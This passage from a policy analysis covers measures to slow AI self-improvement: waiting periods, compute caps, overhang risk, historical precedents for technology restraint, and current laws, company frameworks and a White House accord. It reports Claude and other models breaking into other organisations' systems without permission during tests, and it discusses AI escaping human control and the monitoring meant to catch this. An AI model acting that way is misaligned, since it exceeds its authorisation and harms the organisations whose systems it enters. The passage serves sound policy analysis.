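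A waiting period delays the research milestone by about the length of the wait, and the white-collar milestone by nearly twice that. The white-collar delay is longer because it includes the research delay, and because a fixed wait holds back more progress once progress is fast, as in the three-month example in the previous section.

Because research continues during the wait, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days is mostly a delay, though it also lengthens the acceleration by one and a half to three months. Lifland calls it a good first step but recommends a longer waiting period.

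The 14-day period is more controversial. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) says he is nearly speechless at how inadequate it is. He supposes that Anthropic would release six more generations of its AI model, Claude, before it could no longer stop its AI from taking control. If all progress halted for 14 days per generation, that point would be delayed by 84 days in total. He considers this estimate generous, because there may be fewer than six generations left and progress would not really halt.

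In the simulation, a 14-day waiting period delays the white-collar milestone by about four weeks, a third of Häggström's figure, and only if the developer keeps the rule throughout the acceleration. A day before Häggström wrote, Lifland had called the period "non-negligible" and said it would give a company practice with the technique. Lifland was comparing it with doing nothing, while Häggström compares it with stopping altogether. Häggström has the better case on the size of the delay, because four weeks is much smaller than the uncertainty about when either milestone will arrive. Most of the value of a 14-day period would therefore have to come from making a longer one easier to adopt.

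### Why delaying a training run does so little

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a new model. Lifland estimates that postponing it for six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although this sounds like a bigger sacrifice than waiting 14 days to use a finished model.

The main reason is that the developer still has its staff, its existing AI researchers and its chips, and can spend the six weeks finding better algorithms. When the run starts, it uses those algorithms and produces a better model than it would have six weeks earlier. A waiting period, in contrast, keeps the newest AI out of the research, which slows the discovery of the next algorithms.

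The model multiplies all the computing power that the developer has spent on training so far by the current efficiency of its software, so gains in efficiency can make up for lost computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that a six-week delay lowers the training total by 5%. If software efficiency is rising tenfold a year, it makes up the loss in about eight days. If AI has already made software progress three times as fast, this takes less than three days. In most of the group's simulations, most progress comes from software.

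Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The multiplication is a likely cause, because it applies each new algorithm even to computing power that the developer spent before anyone had discovered the algorithm. In reality, a developer benefits from a new algorithm only after training a model with it. But even if the true delay were several times longer, it would still be shorter than the six weeks the developer gave up.

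### Compute caps

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a developer's computing power that goes to capabilities R&D. The cap would cover experiments, training, data generation and the AI systems that help with any of these. Their example developer uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities R&D and 19% for serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

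Cutting the share of computing power used for research from 64% to 15% leaves the developer with less than a quarter of its research computing power. If its total computing power grows by 180% a year, as the AI Futures model roughly assumes, the cap returns its research computing power to the level of about 17 months earlier. A delay of around a year is plausible for a cut of that size, since the developer would keep its staff and existing software.

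At the same growth rate, 15% of the developer's total computing power would, after about 17 months, equal the 64% it used before. A cap on the share of computing power therefore works mostly as a delay unless regulators tighten it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a stricter cap as one possible stopgap. It would hold spending on research compute at zero or at 10% of spending at the end of 2026. Under the 10% version, research computing power could grow only as chips got cheaper. That would be closer to a ceiling, and it could stop progress if useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

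A minimum share for safety research would not necessarily have the same effect. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the developer takes the extra computing power for safety from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. Larsen and Dean's example developer could meet a 15% safety minimum by serving fewer customers and still use 64% of its computing power for capability research. To slow capabilities, a rule has to limit capability research directly or reserve so much computing power for other uses that little remains for it.

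AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) takes the second approach. It simulates a rule that reserves 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results and code the developer must publish. That leaves 5% for capabilities, to which the simulation adds another 5% because the published safety work would also yield some capability gains.

### Caps and waiting periods compared

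In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, judge compute caps to be about as good as, or slightly better than, waiting periods, which they call "deployment lags". They also consider a freeze, which bars models above a set capability level from doing AI research. They describe the post as rougher than usual and say the ranking could easily change.

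A compute cap slows research immediately, even if AI does little of the work, because every experiment needs computing power. A waiting period has little effect while AI improves slowly and a large effect once it improves quickly. In August, the group simulated a nine-month waiting period alongside its compute minimums. With the waiting period, progress was faster at low levels of capability and slower at high levels.

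The time gained at high levels is probably worth more. AI Futures Project argues that going too fast is most dangerous late in the acceleration, and that more capable AI could also do more useful safety work in that time. A waiting period also has a political advantage. If AI does not rapidly improve itself, the rule will impose little burden, so people who expect that outcome should have little reason to oppose it.

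A waiting period may slow progress too little before AI research is automated. If the feedback loop is weak and progress comes mostly from more chips, a waiting period would have almost no effect, while a compute cap would still reduce the number of experiments. elifland and romeo would combine the two if that were politically possible, and otherwise support whichever is more feasible.

A fixed wait or percentage is easier to check and simulate than a rule based on each model's assessed risk, but it has little connection to how dangerous a given model is. Under a risk-based rule, a company would have to convince auditors with a "safety case", an argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. In August, the group considered risk-based limits the best system in principle. By late November, Westover was arguing that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case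 for a dangerous model. Auditors under commercial pressure might approve models anyway, and the rule would then cause no delay.

### How far to trust the numbers

Lifland says the waiting-period results are highly uncertain and are medians of wide distributions. The group's dates are sensitive to its assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises an earlier version of the group's model that was based on time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. Changing one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

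In August 2026, the group switched from time horizons to coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons. They now estimate how fast uplift is growing and extrapolate to the level they expect from an Automated Coder. This avoids the parameter that METR criticised, but later stages of the model depend on similar guesses.

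One of those guesses concerns research taste. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the model that separates two kinds of taste. One kind helps a researcher predict whether a small experiment's result will hold at large scale. The other helps a researcher judge whether a good score reflects anything of real value, and it is harder to train because those judgments are harder to check. The variant predicts automation of white-collar work in June 2027 if both kinds improve at the AI Futures model's rate, and in February 2029 if the second kind improves at a sixth of that rate. This 20-month difference is four times the largest delay from a waiting period in the table.

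The estimated delays are more robust than the dates, because each is the difference between two runs with the same assumptions. An error that shifts both runs by a year cancels out, but an error about how fast progress accelerates does not, because a 90-day-old model is further behind when progress is faster. If ronbodkin's slower version is right, a waiting period would probably delay the explosion by less than Lifland estimates, but the explosion would also be smaller.

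An outside model gives some support for the importance of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that if computing power grows half as fast, AI time horizons also grow half as fast. The model assumes that software progress depends on computing power for experiments, which rules out a software explosion. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of compute limits in ordinary conditions than about their effect during the acceleration that a cap would be meant to slow.

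### Loopholes and late starts

Lifland's estimate for the 60 to 90 day period "generously" assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. The proposal he was responding to covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under that wording, a developer could make many small improvements and use each one immediately if none was significant by itself. The delay could then be much shorter than two months.

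annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to close this gap. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The rule would compare each version with the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements would add up until they triggered it. The developer could keep training throughout.

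Exemptions for small models could be a bigger problem. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) examines a California bill that combines a compute cap with a waiting period but exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Algorithms improve so fast that a new model below this limit can probably outperform older, larger models that have completed a waiting period of several months. A developer could use the small model for research and lose almost nothing. The paper estimates, "quite optimistically", that the bill could gain about a year.

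The rule's start date matters just as much. The analysts' median forecasts for full automation of AI research range from May 2027 to later that year, and the bill would take effect in April. If those forecasts are right, a law that took the usual time to pass would come after the first milestone and could delay only what followed.

The AI Futures Project also has a stake in the results, because it campaigns for a slowdown. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. The group's case looks stronger if what a company has offered causes little delay and what the group proposes causes a lot, and the largest delay in the table is for its own compute cap. The group does publish its model for others to run, and it praises waiting periods despite finding their effect modest. Its estimates are still the most detailed available for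 these rules, but the one-year figure for a cap most needs an independent test.

### Hardware that accumulates during a pause

A pause could also make later progress faster. Chip factories would keep producing chips that developers were not allowed to use for research, and developers could put all of them to work at once when the pause ended. Researchers call this stored potential an overhang. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, it would cause rapid progress only if the restriction ended suddenly, through repeal or evasion, and developers could then catch up on most of the progress they had missed.

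A compute cap could easily meet the first condition. If a legislature repealed the 15% cap after a year, Larsen and Dean's example developer could immediately raise its research computing power more than fourfold by moving chips from serving customers back to research. The second condition is harder to meet, because the developer would also have missed a year's worth of software research. More chips allow more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so the developer would probably recover only part of the lost year.

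Making up part of the lost time could still do harm, because the fast progress would come at a worse time. With computing power growing by 180% a year, a developer that reached a given capability a year late would have nearly three times as many chips as if it had reached it on time. The most dangerous part of the acceleration would then take less time than without the cap. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly argues against pausing too early, because a pause that ends before the critical period may not lengthen that period and could shorten it.

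Hardware would accumulate during a pause only if investors kept funding it. wolajacy (2026), who opposes a pause, argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart. On this view, a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress, and few new chips would accumulate. Progress could then be delayed for far longer than the pause itself lasted.

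A ban that left chips idle would cut off revenue and probably discourage new orders. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal for a pause would instead require developers to use all their computing power to serve customers, so the chips would keep earning money and companies would have reason to buy more. That makes a funding collapse less likely and an overhang more likely. Software improvements could also build up during the pause, since developers might prepare training data in advance and human engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

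A waiting period creates less of an overhang, because research and training continue on all the available chips, leaving no large stock of unused hardware. If a 90-day wait ended suddenly, the developer could immediately use models up to three months newer than the ones it had been using, which would be a noticeable jump late in the acceleration.

The risk is greatest after a long international halt, because more chips could accumulate. AI Futures Project calls such unused computing power "dry tinder" that could enable a very fast acceleration if the agreement collapsed. Regulators who expected to lift a cap could reduce the risk by raising it in steps. If they raised a 15% cap by two percentage points a month, the example developer would need about two years to return to 64%, and regulators could stop at any step if capabilities rose faster than they expected.

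## Technologies that law or public opposition slowed in the past

A waiting period or a compute cap works only if somebody adopts it and developers obey it. The history of other technologies gives some idea of how often that happens. Societies have held back technologies that many people wanted, sometimes for decades. These restraints usually delayed a technology or kept it out of particular countries, and rarely stopped it everywhere.

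AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. Its researchers have studied nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials in depth. The table adds three cases of restraint and two in which people evaded it.

| Technology | Restraint began | Main means | Effect |
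|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US | About 1971 | Safety rules and lawsuits, alongside weak demand | Delay for plants under construction, ceiling on the fleet |
| Genetically modified crops in the EU | 1998 | A minority of governments blocked approvals | Six-year delay to approvals, near-stop in shops |
| Gene splicing | 1974 | Scientists' voluntary moratorium | Delay of about seven months |
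| Solar geoengineering | 1970s | Taboo among scientists, campaigns against experiments | Long delay to research |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | 1974 | Ethics boards | Delay |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1997 | National bans and professional norms | Stop so far |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1972 | Treaty | None, because the programme grew in secret |
| Exports of encryption software | Before 1991 | Licences | Temporary ceiling on commercial products |

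### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities ordered 42 nuclear reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975. They ordered two in 1978 and then none for at least 25 years. By 2003 they had cancelled 124 of the 259 they had ordered, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

Construction also became much slower and more expensive. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s. After adjusting for inflation, costs excluding interest rose from roughly $1,000 to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity.

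Regulations for nuclear plants changed while the plants were being built, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators added hundreds more requirements. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and a median construction time 2.2 times as long.

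An earlier shock was a 1971 court ruling that subjected reactor licensing to a new environmental law. The Energy Information Administration still counted eight construction permits in 1972 and 14 in 1973, so the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* overstates the effect when it says that licensing "ground to a halt for two years". The essay, by a co-author of the main study of reactor costs, more usefully reports that reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer and cost about 25% more.

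Regulation was only one cause of the rising cost of building nuclear plants. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. New safety rules drove some of this increase, but management was also poor. Skilled workers were unproductive for three quarters of their scheduled hours, mainly because of problems such as missing tools and clashes between crews.

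The team attributed about 30% of the increase in the cost of the reactor's containment building between 1976 and 2017 to direct interference for safety reasons. Regulation's true share is probably higher, because safety was also one motive for the redesigns, which the team counted separately.

France built its standard reactors in 65 to 90 months over much of the same period, so the technology alone does not explain the American delays. This suggests that different decisions would have avoided much of the delay. South Korea's costs fell by about 40% from its first reactor to its latest, but Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified cost figures from South Korea, Japan and China are largely missing.

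Weak demand is a bigger complication. Reactor orders collapsed four years before Three Mile Island, and utilities had cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978. The trade magazine POWER (2018) lists low forecasts of electricity demand, financing problems and competition from coal among the reasons for cancellations. These are commercial reasons rather than human bottlenecks. American regulators were therefore restraining a technology that utilities had already begun to abandon.

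Even so, the number of reactors kept growing for years because utilities finished many of the plants they had ordered. The country had 42 operable reactors at the end of 1973 and 112 in 1990. By 2003 the number had fallen to 104, but those reactors produced 32% more electricity than the 112 had in 1990, because operators ran them at 88% of their maximum output instead of 66%.

A freeze on new data centres could have a similar result if it exempted those under construction. Companies would finish them and then get more out of the chips they had. But a reactor can't run above 100% of its capacity, while AI software is still far from its physical limits.

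Restraints on nuclear power are easing now that demand has returned. In November 2026, after an 18-month review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of a plant in Texas, its third permit for an advanced reactor that year (NRC, 2026). *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* (Rowe, 2026) links a permit issued that September to a race among utilities and technology companies to find more electricity.

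Past restraint of nuclear power will still affect supply for years. Dow, the chemical company behind the Texas plant, has not yet decided whether to build it. The plant would start up early in the next decade at best, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) contrasts France, which gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors, with Italy, where voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster. Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, a few months after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

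### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crop product between October 1998 and 2004, when it allowed imports of a canned sweetcorn, according to Reuters' *EU prepares for bruising WTO ruling in biotech case*. France and Germany led a group of governments with enough votes to block any approval, as the German broadcaster DW explains. They could therefore maintain a moratorium through the existing approval procedure, without passing a law.

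The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delays" in approving genetically modified (GM) products. The European Commission said it had never banned safe GM products and pointed to more than 30 it had approved (CORDIS, *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*).

Winning the case did little for the exporters. *Contested frames* (Lieberman and Zito) reports that the WTO imposed no sanctions and that GM foods were still not readily available in the EU four years later. The legal restraint lasted about six years, but public distrust kept the products out of most shops after it ended.

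Meanwhile, the area planted with GM crops worldwide grew 60-fold between 1996 and 2006, to 102 million hectares in 22 countries, according to the United Nations trade body UNCTAD. Europe's opposition greatly reduced the use of GM crops there but did not prevent rapid growth elsewhere. This supports Davidson and colleagues' expectation that regulation would affect where a full-stack explosion happens.

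### Restraint by researchers and ethics boards

Scientists have sometimes restrained their own research much faster than a legislature could. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and researchers largely complied. In February 1975 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that depended on each experiment's risk, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976.

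The moratorium delayed research by about seven months, and by 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria. The pause is an encouraging but limited precedent for a voluntary pause in AI research, because the field was small, it had hardly any commercial products to protect, and the scientists who asked for the pause wanted to resume their work.

A taboo among researchers can last much longer. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Scientists had proposed the idea by the 1970s, but most avoided studying it until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on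 it had risen more than 20-fold.

The norm had restrained a whole field for about three decades, but one respected scientist was able to end much of its effect. Opposition to outdoor experiments was more durable. Opponents argued that nobody had shown the experiments to be safe, but their opposition kept researchers from collecting the evidence.

Vaccine research is a case of restraint under much greater pressure. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, which can be faster than waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. But the first challenge trial of a Covid vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

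The ethics boards responsible for this caution date from a US law of 1974, and researchers had long accepted their authority when the pandemic began. AI Impacts also points to the boards' incentives, since people blame a regulator for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. A board with the power to approve AI training runs or the internal use of new models might become just as cautious.

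Human reproductive cloning comes closer to being a technology stopped worldwide. In 1997 scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since. However, few people want a cloned baby, and cloning is dangerous for the child. Editing the genes of embryos faces similar opposition, but one scientist was enough to break the norm. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

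### Evasion

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. AI Impacts cites Soviet biological weapons research as the best example of a government secretly doing something widely considered unethical. A state could hide such work because ordinary medicine uses the same buildings, equipment and skills.

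Encryption software was even harder to contain, because anyone could copy it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Supporters later published the code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into computers.

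Until the government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000, they often led large companies to sell deliberately weakened versions of their products to foreign customers. The rules limited mainstream exports but did not keep the technology from anyone determined to get it.

### How AI research compares

Nuclear reactors are easy to find, so a regulator would soon notice one being built without permission. The largest AI data centres and chip factories are also easy to find, so opponents can protest against them and officials can withhold permits. The research inside is much harder to see. AI Impacts warns that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. The methods that worked against nuclear power would therefore work much better against a full-stack explosion than against a software explosion.

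A technology is also easier to restrain when few companies produce it. Westinghouse and General Electric supplied the vast majority of American reactors, and every plant needed a licence from the same agency. Similarly, a small number of companies control most of the computing power for frontier AI. But better algorithms keep making it cheaper to reach any given level of capability, so the number of organisations that a rule must cover will grow. A rule that lasts for decades, as nuclear regulation did, would have to cover far more developers than one that lasts a year.

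AI differs most in demand from the technologies that were successfully slowed. Utilities were cancelling reactors before the accident, and many Europeans did not want GM food, but AI companies' revenue is growing fast. In a comment on the forum essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a reader argues that politicians will find strict rules harder to support for AI than for nuclear power, because a company can train and release a system within a year and might recover its costs a few years later.

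Companies also have less reason to fight for a technology when most of its benefits go to others. Much of the gain from replacing coal with nuclear power would have come as cleaner air, which no utility could sell. Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by having a vaccine two months earlier. AI Impacts considers this limited private gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. It expects AI's value to be easier for companies to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. AI developers would therefore have a strong reason to fight rules that a utility might have accepted.

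A frightening accident could outweigh some of that commercial pressure, even if it killed few people. Studies found no detectable health effects from Three Mile Island, and Japan's government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, yet Fukushima led Germany to close all its reactors. But the reaction might not target the most dangerous activity. After Chernobyl, much of the public concluded that nuclear power should end altogether, although the disaster was also a reason to design better reactors. An AI accident might similarly lead to restrictions on public chatbots but not on AI research inside companies.

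Restrictions on use may also slow the development of AI less than they slowed that of nuclear power. Nuclear engineers learned by building plants, and at first costs fell by a roughly constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. From around 1970, regulations and opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn, the technology stayed expensive, and demand fell further. AI Impacts is unsure how far this applies to AI, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems with little deployment.

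Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, reaches a similar conclusion from a broader set of cases. Unilateral restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain development path with no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas judged these features absent or weaker for AI. Public opinion may have changed since 2022, but AI now has far more profitable products.

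In several of these cases, restraint took effect quickly because the necessary institution already existed. US regulators issued four full-power reactor licences in 1978, none in 1979 and two in 1980, because they could pause a process they controlled. European governments used votes they already had, and ethics boards applied rules from the 1970s to a pandemic in 2020. If fully automated AI research made progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, a legislature that first had to create an agency would probably act too late. Rules already in force, or a moratorium among researchers, would have a better chance of taking effect in time.

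### Why the cases do not give a success rate

These cases show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier work for examples of restraint. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases of restraint that AI Impacts has investigated and eleven that are only plausible. Nobody has compiled a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to restrain, so the success rate can't be calculated.

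Maas argues that history may also hide cases where restraint succeeded. Plans that states abandoned are less well remembered than the weapons they built, and later observers may assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. This bias makes restraint look rarer than it was. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment but says that many need much more analysis. Searching for such cases makes restraint look more common than it was, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

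The causes are often uncertain too. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to cultural preferences, including a belief that petrol cars were more masculine. But early batteries were also poor, and better ones might have changed customers' minds. If technical problems explain many of the 160 cases, those cases provide little evidence about the effects of law or public opposition.

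Nuclear weapons come closest to providing a rate at which states hold back from a technology. Maas reports that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, but some states still built the weapons. An intelligence explosion would likewise need only one country, or perhaps one company, to go ahead, so restraint by most developers would not be enough to prevent it.

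None of these technologies could speed up its own development as AI might. Reactors did not design better reactors, so a year's delay set progress back by roughly a year, and engineers also missed what they would have learned from the plants they didn't build. An early restriction on AI would also delay the systems that would have done the next round of research, so its effect could be larger. Once AI was speeding up its own development, each month of delay in adopting a rule would allow more progress than the last, a problem that regulators of earlier technologies did not face.

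## Laws, bills and company commitments on self-improving AI

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union limits how fast a company may use its own AI to build better AI. A few laws require companies to assess the risks and report on them. The measures that would slow this feedback loop directly are all bills, proposals or promises that a company can withdraw.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Part of the loop it touches | Possible effect |
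|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Reporting on models used inside the company | No direct effect |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | No direct effect |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Risk assessment of models for the European market | Short delay at most |
| Company safety frameworks | Voluntary, partly enforceable under SB 53 | Models above a capability threshold | Stop, if the company keeps its word |
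| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Monitoring and audits | No direct effect |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | Ability to shut a model down | Stop, if somebody uses the switch |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress | Development of all advanced models | Delay, then a stop |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Planned bill in Congress | Models that improve themselves | Stop until an agency approves |
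| California's SB 27 | State bill | Research compute and use of new models | Delay |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Proposal by Anthropic's chief executive | Use of new models in research | Mostly delay |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Anthropic's pledge | Use of new models in research | Short delay |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Anthropic's pledge | Start of one training run | Delay of days |
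| Limits based on text prediction | Proposal by OpenAI's leaders | Capability of each new model | Ceiling that rises as safeguards improve |

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

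Unlike most AI rules, SB 53 therefore covers models that nobody outside the company can use. But the company decides how much risk is acceptable, and it does not need permission to use a new model for research. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which the law's main duties begin to apply.

Quarterly summaries could also be too infrequent. In the earlier example of a software loop with r at 1.2 and no waiting period, the twentieth doubling of efficiency takes about 20 days. At that pace, software efficiency would rise more than 20-fold between summaries.

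SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less computing power than that. SB 53 counts later tuning as well as the main training run, so its total for a model could be higher than Kaplan's. If the totals for those frontier models are still below the threshold, the law's definition of a frontier model excludes some of the most capable models.

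New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments then made it similar to California's SB 53. From January 2027, companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will oversee them. Neither state's law limits the speed of research.

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

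A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that could create systemic risk, and it calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

However, the Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market. It exempts research and development before that point, and its preamble excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it for research until June and then releases only the successor. The first model might never come under the Act, even though it did the research that drives the feedback loop.

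In *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (2026), Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper find three gaps in how American and European rules cover AI systems used inside the companies that develop them. Ambiguous definitions can leave these systems out. One-time assessments miss later changes to a system that its developer keeps improving. Regulators also know much less than the company about what it is running internally. Chan and colleagues also find that current law does too little about internal use.

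The gaps matter most for a software explosion, which could begin with models that a company never sells. If legislators closed all three, regulators would be better informed, but they would still need the power to delay or forbid a particular use of AI in research.

### What companies have promised in their own frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so its practical effect depends on what developers commit to in them. Several frameworks set thresholds for AI that improves AI.

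The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. A model reaches the "high" level if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches the "critical" level if it can fully automate AI research, or if it has produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI promises stronger security at the high level, and at the critical level it promises to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

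A halt would be a complete stop, but the speed test could trigger it late. In the projection based on Ho and Whitfill's estimates, progress becomes five times as fast after about 15 months and ten times as fast only about two months later. If OpenAI waited for several months of fivefold progress, the pace would be above tenfold by then. OpenAI measures speed against 2024, so the trigger would come somewhat sooner if progress had already sped up before full automation. The other test, whether a model can do all the research, could be met even sooner, although staff would have to judge it.

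The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. The company says it will review the safety case for such models before releasing them or using them internally on a large scale. This commitment addresses internal use more directly than the EU AI Act does, but Google would be reviewing its own work.

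Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it adopted a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* without that unconditional commitment, partly because stopping alone would achieve little if competitors carried on. SB 53 allows such revisions as long as the company publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore drop a commitment to stop just when keeping it would hurt the company most.

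### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as a new term for AI in general. That day he also ordered federal agencies to use the term.

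The accord followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the text, each company should set up four layers of control:

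- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including whether they break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- A committee of independent directors oversees the teams and auditors and receives their reports.

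The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. According to the text, it may one day "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord is not legally binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump, who called it morally binding, said AI companies should police themselves. It also names no auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026).

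A company could comply fully without slowing the feedback loop. The first layer applies during training, so it covers models that are still inside the company. But the auditors would assess whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A company that intended AI to do all its research, and had controls consistent with that, could pass every audit.

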